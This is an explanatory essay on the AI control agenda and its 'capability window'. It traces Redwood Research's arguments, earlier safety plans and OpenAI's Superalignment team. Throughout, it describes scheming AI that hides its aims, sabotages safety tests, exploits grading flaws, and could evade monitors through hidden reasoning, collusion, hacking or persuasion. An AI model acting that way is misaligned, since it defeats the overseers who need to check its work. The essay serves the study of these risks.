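# The AI control agenda and its capability window: safety research planned for near-term AI systems

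## What AI control is and what it means to tie research to a capability level

AI control is a branch of AI safety research that studies how to use AI systems safely when they may be working against the people who built them. Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, set out the agenda in a December 2023 paper and a long essay in January 2024. Teams at AI companies and in the British government have since taken it up. Most of its methods resemble computer security practices, such as limiting what the system can access and having someone check the actions that could do the most harm.

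The founders of the control agenda recognized its limits from the start, writing in Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* that the approach "won't work for arbitrarily powerful AIs". They expected it to work on the first AI systems able to do a great deal of useful safety work, and to fail later, when systems become too capable for anyone to contain or even test properly. Redwood is therefore spending years on methods that it expects to stop working as AI advances.

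Tying research to a capability level could be prudent, because the first dangerous systems will presumably come before the vastly superhuman ones, and somebody has to deal with them. It could also be self-defeating, because research takes years, AI improves quickly, and a method that suits a narrow band of capability may be ready only as AI moves past that band. Nobody could settle the matter in January 2024, because it depended on how long AI would stay in the band and whether anyone would use the methods during that time.

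### Scheming, alignment and control

Control addresses the danger of scheming, in which an AI system hides its aims and chooses actions that raise its chance of eventually gaining power. Much bad behaviour by AI is not scheming. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the agenda's founders, described a borderline case in an interview with Filan (2024), *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt*. Suppose that a model (a trained AI system, such as the one behind ChatGPT) has learned to exploit small flaws in how people grade its work, then finds a much larger flaw, exploits that too, and does real damage. Greenblatt would not call this model a schemer, because it was doing the same thing all along. A schemer does good work now to gain influence later. It will therefore also behave well in tests, and it may sabotage the experiments that researchers run to expose it.

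Redwood Research distinguishes two lines of defence, alignment and control. Alignment means making sure an AI system does not have aims that would lead it to work against its developers. Control means making sure the system cannot cause a catastrophe even if it is trying to get around their safety measures. A scheming model can cause a catastrophe only if both defences fail. Redwood's founders wanted AI companies to have both, and called for at least roughly as much investment in control as in alignment.

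Many people in the field say "aligned" when they mean "safe". The founders of the control agenda object to this because a developer who relies on control has to stay vigilant for as long as the system runs, and may see no need to if they think of the system as aligned.

Their favourite comparison is with a company that takes security seriously. Such a company cannot make sure that every employee is honest, so its security doesn't depend on that. It assumes that an employee is working for the other side and arranges its systems so that this person cannot do unacceptable harm. Redwood Research wanted AI companies to think about their models in the same way, working on alignment but assuming it may have failed and staying safe regardless. The idea has spread beyond its founders. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, makes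 alignment the first line of defence and control the second, which treats the AI system as an "untrusted insider".

Much of control's appeal is that it is easier to test than alignment. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told Filan that good behaviour proves little about alignment, since a schemer would behave well too. To test whether a model can defeat a given safeguard, a team of people can play the model's part, look for the best attack available to it, and see how far they get. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that runs the field's annual conference jointly with Redwood, similarly describes control in *ControlConf 2026* (2026) as turning safety into a question about capabilities. These exercises can still go wrong, so the founders reckoned that if one yielded an estimate below 1% for the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model, the real figure would be more like 5% to 20%.

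This is also why the safety argument is temporary. An argument that a model cannot do something holds only while the model remains unable to do it. An argument that the model does not want to do it has no such built-in limit, and would be better if anyone knew how to establish it.

### Who checks whom

If a developer cannot tell by observation whether a model is scheming, it needs another way to decide which models to rely on. An early blog post on AI control, *untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models*, proposes deciding by capability. A model is trusted if its developer judges it too weak to be scheming, and untrusted if it is capable enough that the developer cannot rule scheming out. The terms do not describe a model's character, so a model with entirely benign aims is still untrusted if it is capable enough that it could have been faking them.

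The judgement can be rough. In 2024 Shlegeris classed GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as trusted, partly because its answers were not very smart when it was asked how it would seize power. He told Filan that he wished he had a better reason.

A developer using control has a very capable model that it cannot confirm is safe, and it checks that model's work with weaker models and a limited amount of human attention. This is effective as long as the checkers can tell harmful work from harmless work often enough to make an attack not worth the risk. It fails when the model is so much more capable than the checkers that they approve work they do not understand.

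The gap in ability between the most capable model and its checkers tends to grow. Trusted models can improve only until scheming becomes plausible, when they stop being trusted, and human reviewers improve slowly if at all. The most capable model has no such ceiling. Better tools may help the checkers use their abilities more fully, which would keep control workable for longer, but Redwood Research accepted that those abilities are fundamentally limited and that developers would eventually need methods that scale further. Greenblatt told Filan that control applies "for some period but not for forever".

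### Research with a stated range

Control is an example of what one can call capability-indexed research, in which researchers state in advance the range of AI capability their methods are meant for. For control, this range is the capability window, in which AI is useful enough to reduce later risks substantially, dangerous without safeguards, and still controllable. The founders had to argue that such a window exists, and their critics have since disputed how much of the total risk lies inside it.

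The clearest second example is Google DeepMind's plan, in which Shah and colleagues address "Exceptional AGI", artificial general intelligence that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They leave the novel risks of superintelligence to future work because they assume that general capabilities will not make large sudden jumps as long as computing power and research effort rise gradually. If that is right, a developer can prepare for the next few steps up in scale, observe the results, and then prepare for the following few, without needing a method that is robust to any possible AI.

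The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has drawn up a series of control levels, ranging from models incapable of competent scheming to models far better at it than any human. The safeguards are meant to change from one level to the next.

These groups measure capability differently. DeepMind compares a model with skilled human workers, AISI looks at how good it is at scheming, and Redwood looks at the gap between the model and whoever is checking it. A system could fall short of the 99th percentile in most professions and still be far better at hacking than anyone reviewing its code. That system would be comfortably within range under DeepMind's plan but not under Redwood's. Stating a range is useful, but a developer cannot tell from the range alone when its AI has left it.

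The contrasting approach is to look for methods that work at any level of capability. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described his version in *My research methodology* (2021). He proposes a way of training AI, then tries to imagine circumstances, however exotic, in which it would produce a model that deceives people and resists correction. If he finds one plausible story, he rejects the proposal, looks for a way around the problem and starts again. A method that passed this test should work even for someone who has no idea what future AI will look like or how quickly it will come, an advantage that a capability-indexed plan cannot offer.

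The drawback is that the task may be impossible, as Christiano acknowledged. He put the chance of finding a strategy that even appears to work at 25% to 50%. He also thought there was about an even chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only experimental work would matter. According to a later account of ARC's research, ARC has made good progress on estimating how a neural network will behave without running it on samples. The same account says that, in the part of the agenda concerned with finding structure in a trained network, ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem, and that it will be years before ARC can test its ideas about what to align a model to.

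The choice depends partly on timing. Shah and colleagues grant that some approaches could give stronger theoretical guarantees, but doubt that those approaches will be ready in time. They think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, and they want measures that a developer could apply at short notice to its existing training methods.

Shlegeris explained the timing of control in similar terms in an interview recorded in February 2025, *Buck Shlegeris on controlling AI that wants to take over*. He said that when AI might have been ten or fifty years off, it was reasonable to think about the endpoint, meaning systems drastically more intelligent than people. Once very capable and dangerous AI looked plausible within two to seven years, the "intermediate zone" before that endpoint deserved much closer attention. This argument is awkward because the belief that AI is close, which makes the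 zone worth planning for, also gives reason to expect that AI will pass through it quickly.

The contrast may also be less sharp than it looks. Daniel Filan told his guests that he tended to think of his job as aligning arbitrarily smart AI, so a technique that fails on such AI leaves a problem for somebody to solve. Shlegeris replied that almost none of the work competent researchers do applies directly to arbitrarily powerful AI, whatever they may say about their aims. Greenblatt added that nearly everything depends on bootstrapping, in which methods that work on one generation of AI help people make the next one safe.

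This seems right for experimental work. An experiment on today's models supports conclusions about models somewhat like them, so the research has a range even if nobody states it. The claim is less fair to theoretical work like Christiano's, which tries to avoid having one. But if most safety research has a range, stating it is an advantage because other people can check whether AI has moved beyond it. Otherwise, a method could stop working without anybody noticing.

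### Three ways to become obsolete

An agenda of this kind can lose its value in three different ways, and people who predict that control "will become obsolete" do not always say which one they mean.

Research tied to a capability window comes too late, however good it is, if AI passes the top of the window before developers have put the methods to use. Redwood Research's founders thought that if a company builds more powerful AI as fast as it can, less than a year might separate the first transformatively useful system from the first uncontrollable one. The methods need to have done their job before AI leaves the window. If companies use control for three years, get a great deal of safety research out of their AI systems, and only then build a system that control can't handle, the agenda has gone roughly to plan.

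AI can also arrive with a different mix of abilities from the one researchers assumed. Capability has many dimensions, so a plan tied to a capability level contains many guesses about what a system at that level will be good at and how it will work. For example, control researchers have relied a good deal on the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers, which people or other models can read. In 2024 the field's founders already named hidden reasoning as one of the main ways the first very useful systems could turn out to be uncontrollable.

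Aryan Bhatt raised a similar worry two years later, at the conference that *ControlConf 2026* describes. He warned that many current techniques would become obsolete or need substantial changes if AI companies lost readable chains of thought or moved heavily to continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its release. Such a system could fall in the middle of the capability window by any general measure of ability and still defeat methods designed for its level. The risk of a mismatch is hard to avoid while researchers have to design for systems that do not exist yet, and nearly all the conference's keynote speakers agreed that most of the danger was still to come.

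Control could also be replaced by something better. Greenblatt described to Filan several ways the period of control could end. Researchers might align their current systems well enough to stop treating them as suspects. Developers could then let those systems take over making the next generation safe, which people in the field call handoff. The controlled systems might also help find safety methods that work on much more capable AI. Greenblatt called a further possibility "the non-exit exit", in which developers refrain from building anything more powerful for a long time, so AI stays inside the window and control stays in use. *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models* said from the beginning that replacement might be possible, and added that the distinction between trusted and untrusted models would no longer apply if researchers found another way to establish that a model is not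 scheming.

The agenda fails only if it is outgrown or mismatched. In both cases, dangerous AI of the kind it was meant to handle exists, and the agenda gives no protection against it. If alignment methods or a sound handoff replace control, they provide the protection instead. That is not a failure, even if the replacement arrives so early that control never stops an attack. Critics could then say, perhaps rightly, that control research took too many resources, but it would not have failed to protect when it was needed. The founders pursued control as insurance because none of the research directions that might make it unnecessary looked overwhelmingly likely to succeed, possibly not even with ten more years of work.

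A hurried handoff is harder to classify. Suppose a company under pressure from a competitor lets its AI systems take over safety research although nobody has shown that they are aligned. Formally, the company has moved from control to handoff. In practice, it has given up on control because its systems became too capable to check with the effort it was willing to make, which means they have passed the capability level the agenda was meant for. Telling these two cases apart would require knowing what evidence the company had for trusting its AI systems when it stopped checking them.

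## Before December 2023: safety plans aimed at the first useful AI systems

Planning for the first very useful AI systems is older than AI control. By the end of 2023, people worried about AI had been arguing for almost ten years about when safety work is worth doing, and OpenAI had set up a team whose plan centred on AI of roughly human ability. Redwood Research kept that target but added the assumptions that these systems might be scheming and that developers would have to get useful work out of them anyway.

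### When to do safety work

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, considered when to work on existential risks in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. His case for waiting rests on what he called nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take. Someone who spends ten years on the safety of self-improving AI may find that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of research done later.

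Other kinds of work are more valuable the earlier they happen, such as changing direction and training or recruiting people, since recruits go on to recruit others. Ord also considered serial depth, meaning that some work has to be done in sequence, as a builder must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. He was least sure of this factor because the business examples he knew of lasted a couple of years at most. On balance, he wanted the field to spend the next decade mainly on setting its direction and growing, and leave most direct research for later.

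That advice depended on when human-level AI would arrive. Ord used a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among the most prominent researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. If AI is five years away, recruits have little time to become useful and there is less to learn by waiting, so Ord's reasoning favours starting on the direct work.

Nobody knows the date, however, and Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, showed that this uncertainty changes the answer. He compared "soon" (AI within twenty years) with "later" (AI in twenty to seventy years). If AI comes soon, fewer people will have had time to work on its safety, so each extra bit of work counts for more. He assumed that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the total work on it, which makes the value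 of one more unit proportional to 1 divided by that total. The value of extra work on the soon problem, relative to the later one, is then:

p(soon)/p(later) × n(soon)/n(later) × r(later)/r(soon)

Here p is the probability of facing the problem, n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, and r is all the work people will have done on it by the time they need a solution. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues for estimates. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, extra work on the soon problem was worth about three times as much, even though that problem was less than a quarter as likely to arise.

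The result is fragile, since estimates of the last ratio alone ranged from 1.4 to 30. A second model, in which work today attracts more work tomorrow, also made the later problem about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt concluded that the two were of similar value and suggested a portfolio of separate efforts. He also thought that a short deadline could justify making assumptions about what kind of AI will arrive, so that the problem could be solved in at least some cases. Control researchers later made this kind of bet. Cotton-Barratt also saw why people might avoid such bets. If AI does not come soon, twenty years of preparation will look like a waste, even if it was reasonable when it began.

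### A project with five years to prepare

Suppose a team of ten people expects the first very useful AI in five years and wants safeguards ready for it. They know least in the first year, when they cannot tell how the AI will reason or what companies will let it do. Ord's argument implies that they should put off work that depends on those details and start with things that would help in most cases, such as hiring, writing test software and working out which dangers matter most.

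But suppose that designing the safeguards, testing them, fixing them and getting a company to adopt them must happen in that order and take a year each. The team would then have to start designing by the end of the first year, however little it knew and however many people it hired.

Suppose the team thinks the AI is a third as likely to arrive after two years as after five, and plans to double in size at the end of the second year. It will have done 20 person-years of work if the AI arrives after two years, and 80 if it arrives after five. If today's work is equally relevant to both cases, Cotton-Barratt's first formula makes an extra month on the two-year case worth about a third more than a month on the five-year case. The team should therefore have something crude working within two years, even if this delays the better version. A safeguard ready in year six helps only if AI is still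 controllable by then.

### Betting on a technique

In November 2016 Paul Christiano proposed that researchers concentrate on "prosaic" AGI, meaning AGI built with known machine learning methods and without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this at more than 10%, and argued that it was higher if AI came soon, when safety work would also matter most. He guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as important if AI arrived within fifteen years.

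Christiano also responded to the concern about nearsightedness. He argued that if the right approach to alignment depends entirely on some unknown detail of how the AI works, knowing that detail in advance would speed the work up by at most 1 divided by the probability of the most likely option. If that option has a one in four chance, researchers who bet on it lose at most a factor of four, well below Ord's factor of ten. The argument works only if researchers can list the options and the list is short, which Christiano thought was true of the large design choices in machine learning.

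Christiano's proposal, prosaic alignment, had no upper limit on capability, unlike control. He was worried about superhuman systems built with known methods, so the proposal would go out of date if somebody invented a new kind of AI.

Christiano considered what developers could do without alignment. They could refuse to let powerful systems act autonomously, or limit the systems' abilities enough to keep effective control. He thought the world could probably cope this way, but with a significant risk of trouble, because anyone who skimped on the restrictions would gain an economic advantage. His 2018 definition of alignment left out measures such as putting the AI in a very secure box, which the control agenda later took up. He noted a tentative consensus at the time that alignment was the better approach.

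Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley held a stricter standard. Taylor et al. (2016) wrote that a solution which depends on a system's "inability to come up with a particular strategy" is unsatisfactory in the long term. Control relies on such an inability. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, MIRI took success to mean a guarantee that nobody ever creates unaligned intelligences, while Christiano wanted to leave the next generation of intelligences at least as well placed as humans had been when building them. A temporary method can meet Christiano's goal but not MIRI's, so whether the objection counts against the control agenda depends on which goal the work is meant to serve.

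### Assuming a world like today's

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed "nearcasting", which means answering strategic questions as if transformative AI will arrive in a world otherwise much like the present one. His example was an imaginary company, Magma, that has good reason to believe it can build AI able to automate scientific research within about a year. Magma trains its systems with human feedback, as companies did in 2022, and can hold a system back for 6 to 24 months without a competitor releasing a less safe one.

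The assumption makes it possible to ask concretely what Magma should do. It is also most likely to be true if AI comes soon, when people will have the least time to think. Karnofsky hoped that repeating the exercise every so often would show how the advice changes as the world does, though he expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects afterwards. He also acknowledged a flaw in the assumption, which is that a world that still looks ordinary a year before transformative AI arrives would have to change faster than he expected.

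Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* distinguishes futures where the assumption holds from futures where it fails. On its "silent" path, AGI arrives while the main decision-making institutions are still much as they are now, and preparing to automate safety research seems especially important. On another path, AI speeds up the economy first, so by the time anyone can build AGI, AI is a far bigger political issue and governments may be struggling to keep up. A plan made for Magma suits the silent path much better than this second one.

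Nearsightedness may also have become a weaker reason to wait. Karnofsky, by then at the AI company Anthropic, told Robert Wiblin in a later interview that safety work used to be mostly theorising, with little feedback. He said there were now many concrete projects with clear goals, and listed 39.

### Shlegeris's plan of early 2023

Buck Shlegeris borrowed Magma for a talk at an effective altruism conference in the San Francisco Bay Area in early 2023. He described his job as making a particular period of one or two years go well. At the start of that period, AI would not matter very much. By the end, the economy might be doubling every month, and AI systems would be making decisions too quickly for him to help.

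Magma would want its AI to do alignment research, review the work of other AI systems, fix computer security weaknesses before a hostile AI exploited them, and help governments enforce limits on AI development. But the AI might seize power if the company used it freely, and a less careful developer might cause a catastrophe if the company did not use it at all.

Shlegeris thought that developers would probably train such systems with human feedback and have other AI systems help the human graders. They would also test how a system behaved when it seemed to have a chance to take over, and keep it away from decisions where a mistake could be catastrophic. He had no theoretical guarantee that any of this would work, but he was somewhat hopeful because the chatbots of the time did not seem able to keep up a deception for long. He saw the core question as whether AI systems could "pull a long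 con" before people got enough work out of them to solve their problems.

That is very nearly the capability window. Shlegeris also said in the talk that people would plausibly be fine even if they deployed AI systems that wanted to kill them, as long as the systems failed. This premise sets control apart from most earlier plans, and he knew that many alignment researchers disagreed with it. He did not yet have control's method for finding out whether the systems would fail, and he later called the tests in the talk coarse.

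He had second thoughts about his tone before he published the talk. In a preface, he estimated that if companies built transformative AI within ten years and followed a plan like this, the chance of an AI takeover would be about 10% to 20%. He called it totally unacceptable for companies to impose such a risk on the world, and did not think getting AGI a decade sooner could justify it. The risk had seemed low to him partly because he used to estimate a much higher one. Conversations with Ryan Greenblatt and Beth Barnes, who was working on safety standards for AI companies, made him see that this was a mistake.

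Shlegeris still thought the plan was worth having, since he expected companies to do something even riskier. But he now said it made sense only for developers already in dire circumstances after a massive failure of coordination. He hoped coordination could bring the risk down to about 1%. The main ways to do this were to automate research over a decade instead of a year and to find much better arguments for safety, including theoretical work like ARC's.

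The preface shows a danger in planning for one expected situation. Shlegeris had treated making that situation less likely as somebody else's job, and had half forgotten how bad it was. He was also unsure how much the planning had helped, and guessed that thinking carefully about future AI had made his previous year's research perhaps twice as good, but certainly not wildly better.

### Superalignment

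The closest precedent for control was a programme at OpenAI. In July, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. The team planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on vast amounts of computing power to work out how to align much more capable systems.

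The programme therefore had two capability targets, superintelligence and an automated researcher. OpenAI said in a footnote that it named superintelligence rather than AGI because it was unsure how fast AI would develop and preferred to aim for the harder problem. Its staff, however, were mostly going to work on the easier problem of aligning the automated researcher. In the interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike called this researcher an "instrumental goal". He wanted to know by mid-2025 which techniques could align it, to have it mostly finished by mid-2026, and to use it to work on aligning superintelligence in the final year.

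This schedule could shift with AI progress. The team had already tried to get help from GPT-4, but it was not smart enough. Leike said that if AI improved slowly, the project would take longer, but the danger would also be further off. If AI improved quickly, the team would have to change its plan. Filan asked what would happen if capable AI arrived on time but the alignment methods did not. Leike said that OpenAI would have to tell the public and then decide what to do next, which he admitted was "a pretty high-level answer".

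Leike also came close to describing a capability window. He wanted to compare how good a model was at alignment research with how good it was at lying consistently or copying itself off the company's computers, and thought OpenAI could measure both. Filan raised the objection that a model creative enough to do alignment research, and expert enough in how AI goes wrong, might already be dangerous. He asked what would be left for that model to solve if the team could align it. Leike replied that the order in which models gain these skills was an empirical question. He expected the first automated researchers to work on aligning their own successors, which could then take on harder problems.

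Leike's plan differed from control mainly in how much it depended on trusting the AI. He wanted an automated researcher that OpenAI could trust enough to hand work to, and tests that could distinguish it from one that was only pretending to be trustworthy. Researchers who use control don't assume they will have either.

### Why it ended

The team published its first research paper on 14 December 2023, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details automated approach to supervising AI models* (2023) reported. In the paper, a weaker model supervised a stronger one. Five months later Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. The programme had run for ten of its planned 48 months.

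For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Jeremy Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people who knew the team's work. All said the team never received anything close to the promised share, and that OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. One source said OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the end. Five said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its computing power. Another source said the shortage had been there from the start.

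These sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI gave a gentler account in Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), saying it was integrating the work more deeply with its other research. By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more people who had left, including the cofounder John Schulman.

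The immediate causes of the plan's trouble were organisational: a vague promise, a fight over who ran the company, and leaders who gave the chips to other work. The capability target had not yet gone wrong. Leike's first checkpoint was still a year away, and AI had neither advanced faster than the plan assumed nor fallen badly behind it.

The target may have made the team easier to neglect, though. Researchers preparing for AI that does not exist yet have little to show a company that needs its chips for products. After Leike left, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that, in Kahn's account, emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical ways of making future ones safe. This suggests they found work on the distant target less persuasive. But they already knew about the target when OpenAI made its promise, and work on a more modest target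 would have needed chips too.

Control depends on companies in the same way, because only the company that runs a model can put safeguards around it. In his talk, Shlegeris assumed that Magma would be sensible about alignment, but he told the audience that this assumption could very plausibly be "a terrible mistake".

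## December 2023 to January 2024: the argument that a usable window exists

In December 2023, Redwood Research published the experiment that launched AI control. GPT-4 wrote solutions to programming problems, and the researchers treated it as if it might be planting hidden flaws in the code. To check its work, they had GPT-3.5, a weaker model that they trusted, and a small amount of expert labour, with GPT-4 standing in for the experts. Greenblatt told Filan that they wanted to know which safety measures would let a developer get useful code without letting the flaws through.

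The experiment offered a way to measure control, but GPT-4 was not capable enough to transform safety research or seize power. The method's importance depended on AI that did not exist yet. In the January 2024 essay, Greenblatt and Shlegeris argued that this AI would pass through a capability window.

### Three properties and their order

Redwood Research defined three properties of AI systems. A system is *very dangerous* if it could cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, when nobody takes countermeasures. It is *transformatively useful* if fully deploying it could substantially reduce the risk from later AI systems, probably by speeding up research and some other tasks by a large factor, perhaps 30. It is *uncontrollable* if it is so good at evading safeguards, or at sabotaging tests of them, that controlling it is infeasible. An uncontrollable system could still be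 safe if it happened to be aligned.

Greenblatt and Shlegeris expected companies to build models that are both very dangerous and transformatively useful before building any that are uncontrollable. The capability window is the range between these two levels of capability.

If capability could be measured on a single scale, and AI became very dangerous at 40, transformatively useful at 50 and uncontrollable at 70, the window would run from 50 to 70. If AI became transformatively useful only at 75, there would be no window, because any system worth the risk would already be too capable to control. The definition also depends on danger. Shlegeris told Filan that a system that is not dangerous poses no safety problem, and that a dangerous system that is not very useful should stay switched off.

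The upper limit depends partly on the developer. Redwood Research expected that, for sufficiently capable models, any safeguards strong enough to work would make the AI too inefficient to be practical. A company that accepts slower work in return for more checking can therefore raise the limit, perhaps from 70 to 75. A careless company might lose control at 45, before its AI was capable enough to help.

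All these thresholds were still in the future in January 2024, so the claim about their order is a forecast. It rests on several narrower claims, including other forecasts and a judgement about a model already in use.

### Useful AI would also be dangerous

Greenblatt and Shlegeris borrowed most of their examples of useful work from Karnofsky's list of what Magma could do with its AI, such as safety research and fixing security holes. To speed up this work drastically, an AI would need broad knowledge, the ability to make complicated plans, skill in software and research, good communication, and an understanding of its own situation. Redwood Research judged these tasks about as hard as surviving and spreading as an independent agent while gathering power, so a model that could do the tasks could probably do that too.

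This premise is a forecast about general-purpose AI. It would be wrong if narrow tools, such as a program that only predicts the shapes of proteins, were enough to make later AI safe. Developers would then get the benefit without the danger and would not need control. The premise therefore supports the claim that control is necessary, but not the claim that it is feasible.

### Useful AI need not be wildly superhuman

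Control does not work on a model that is "qualitatively wildly superhuman" in certain fields. A skill counts as wildly superhuman if a team of people could not match it, or could not work out how its results came about, even with good tools and months to spend. The classic example is move 37, an unexpected move that the Go program AlphaGo played against a human champion. An AI that is only faster than people, or that searches through more options, doesn't qualify as long as people can follow each step.

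Wildly superhuman ability is harmless in most fields, such as Go. Redwood Research listed hacking, persuasion, and the manipulation of scientific results or conceptual arguments as the main problem areas. A model with such ability in one of these areas would defeat both parts of control, because reviewers could not tell whether its work was safe and testers could not find out how capable it was.

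Greenblatt and Shlegeris thought the first transformatively useful AI would not be wildly superhuman at everything, because a weaker predecessor would already have been useful enough. They thought a model about as capable as a top human scientist would probably be enough, since a company can run a huge number of fast, cheap copies of it. This reasoning assumes that capability rises fairly gradually. If a company went in one step from models that barely help to models far beyond any person, there would be no suitable predecessor.

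An AI of roughly human ability overall might still be far better than humans in one dangerous area, and a developer might even want this. Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model to design proteins directly, with no intermediate tests or written reasoning, and the first designs work very well. If the model is scheming, nobody can tell whether a later protein will also do something terrible. The founders conceded that control could not resolve this case unless the company made the model do the task in a more understandable way, for example by keeping the protein program separate and having the general model use it as a scientist would. They also pointed out that nothing on Karnofsky's list seemed to require superhuman skill in a dangerous field.

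They worried more about a dangerous skill appearing as a side effect of training. Language models are far better than people at predicting the next word of a text, a harmless skill that hardly anybody wants for its own sake. But if the only text available for training were chat logs of people extorting and manipulating each other, a company might struggle to produce a useful model that was not also very good at extortion.

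Greenblatt and Shlegeris thought things were much better than this. They expected hacking, persuasion and the rest to improve roughly in step with general ability, as long as developers didn't train models much more heavily on those skills than on the work they wanted done. On broad tasks such as programming, writing essays and doing research, the models of the time seemed to have strengths and weaknesses not wildly different from a person's. They admitted that they were relying on few examples. They also saw a 30% to 40% chance that early transformatively useful AI would get much of its ability from imitating human thinking, which would keep its abilities closer to ours.

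This premise is a forecast, and it looks weakest on hacking. A company can avoid training its models specifically to manipulate people, but it will certainly want them to program, and deep knowledge of software includes knowing how it breaks. The founders considered whether a model might learn of unknown security flaws just by reading all the world's code. They doubted that a human-level programmer would notice such flaws automatically, and thought a company could probably manage to write new software that most of its models had never seen. That would be a very large job, and the company would have to do it when it was already extremely busy.

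### AI that becomes uncontrollable without warning

A company could also pass the top of the window without knowing it. Filan pointed out that language models sometimes get suddenly good at a random subtask, such as writing limericks, and asked what would happen if the subtask was useful for breaking out. Greenblatt placed this among the top five concerns about the approach. But he had not seen many cases in which a model suddenly gained an important practical ability far out of line with its others.

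Shlegeris thought that few skills would seriously inconvenience a developer, and that each would take an extreme jump in ability. A model would have to be very skilled to invent new attacks on well-defended software on the first try without arousing a weaker model's suspicion. Greenblatt added that the most natural way to become that good is to understand code and the world deeply in general. A model with that understanding would have been very useful before it became so dangerous.

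Filan then turned to persuasion, suggesting that a model that learns by predicting what people write might become excellent at modelling them, and so at manipulating them. Greenblatt was not convinced that this kind of training favours manipulation more than human life does, since dealing with other people mattered enormously in our evolution and programming not at all. He also expected manipulation to consist of many skills that improve at different times, though he did not think the argument was very strong either way.

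Shlegeris suggested that a company training a powerful model could keep testing how much the model can infer about people from what they write, and treat it as an early warning if the model becomes extremely good at this. He thought that point was still some way off because ChatGPT did not seem very perceptive to him. Filan was less sure, since he had heard rumours that models could work out who had written anonymous comments online.

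Both sides argued largely from their impressions of GPT-4, which are weak evidence about its successors. A warning test also works only if the company runs it often enough. Redwood Research suggested repeating control tests during training, for example whenever the effective computing power used had quadrupled. This would catch a steady rise in ability but could miss a jump just after a test.

### Whether a human-level AI could beat the safeguards

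The founders doubted that a model without wildly superhuman skills could get past every safeguard its developer could afford, but this was the view they found hardest to justify briefly. Every control technique they had thought of would fail under some conditions, and their optimism came mostly from working through many cases.

Shlegeris gave Filan a short version of the argument, which compared AI systems to a huge workforce of cheap, fast people who may be thoroughly disloyal. Such a workforce would be transformatively useful and very dangerous by default, but he thought a careful company could probably control it. He immediately added that this was "not a valid argument at all" by itself, since AI systems are not people, though he believed the core of it held up under closer examination.

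A scheming AI would have disadvantages that a disloyal employee does not. The company runs the AI on its own machines, sees everything it does, and can test it in invented situations, so the AI can never be sure that an apparent opportunity is real. It also can't talk to friends outside work. But spies are a small fraction of a company's staff, while AI systems might be doing most of the work and might all cooperate. Shlegeris thought it was unclear whether spies or schemers would be the bigger threat to an AI company's secrets.

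The tests of control also depend on these disadvantages. The people playing the model's part have to find attacks at least as good as the model's own, and Filan doubted that they could if the model was smarter than they were. Greenblatt and Shlegeris replied that the testers are a whole research team with plenty of time and full knowledge of the safeguards, and can try again when an attack fails. The AI knows less and has to succeed the first time. This argument is convincing for AI of roughly human ability, but becomes less so as models get better at finding plans that no team of people would think of.

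Whether the safeguards hold also depends on how hard companies try, so this premise is partly a forecast about companies. Shlegeris guessed that if Google put as much work into control as it puts into security and reliability, it could probably get a huge amount of work out of very powerful AI with relatively little risk of a takeover. Redwood Research estimated that once AI had doubled the speed of a company's work, control would take perhaps 10% of the company's resources, though the founders said it was hard to estimate this well before anybody had seriously tried. That is a lot to ask, given that OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly received little of the computing power it was promised.

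### How much thinking people can read

In 2024, a language model could do only a little reasoning for each token (a word or part of a word) it produced. The founders guessed that for GPT-4 this was equivalent to perhaps a few seconds of human thought. To reason for longer, a model had to write out a readable chain of thought. If future AI worked the same way, it would have trouble planning anything elaborate in secret.

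The founders did not count on AI reasoning staying readable. Greenblatt told Filan there was about a 60% chance that AI would do much more reasoning that nobody could interpret. Redwood Research thought early transformatively useful AI might need the equivalent of several months of human thinking between readable outputs, but probably not much longer. It thought control might work if some tasks required three months of this hidden thought, but not if they required a thousand years.

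The premise is therefore that hidden reasoning will stay limited, and that developers can confine it to separate projects so copies of a model cannot build up a shared secret plan. This is a weaker claim than that AI will keep thinking in plain English. Shlegeris gave the example of an AI working on a mathematical theorem. It could think in any form for the equivalent of a couple of months, as long as the company checked the resulting paper before passing it to other AI systems. If the systems could send each other unlimited messages that nobody could read, the founders thought it would be virtually impossible to stop them from colluding.

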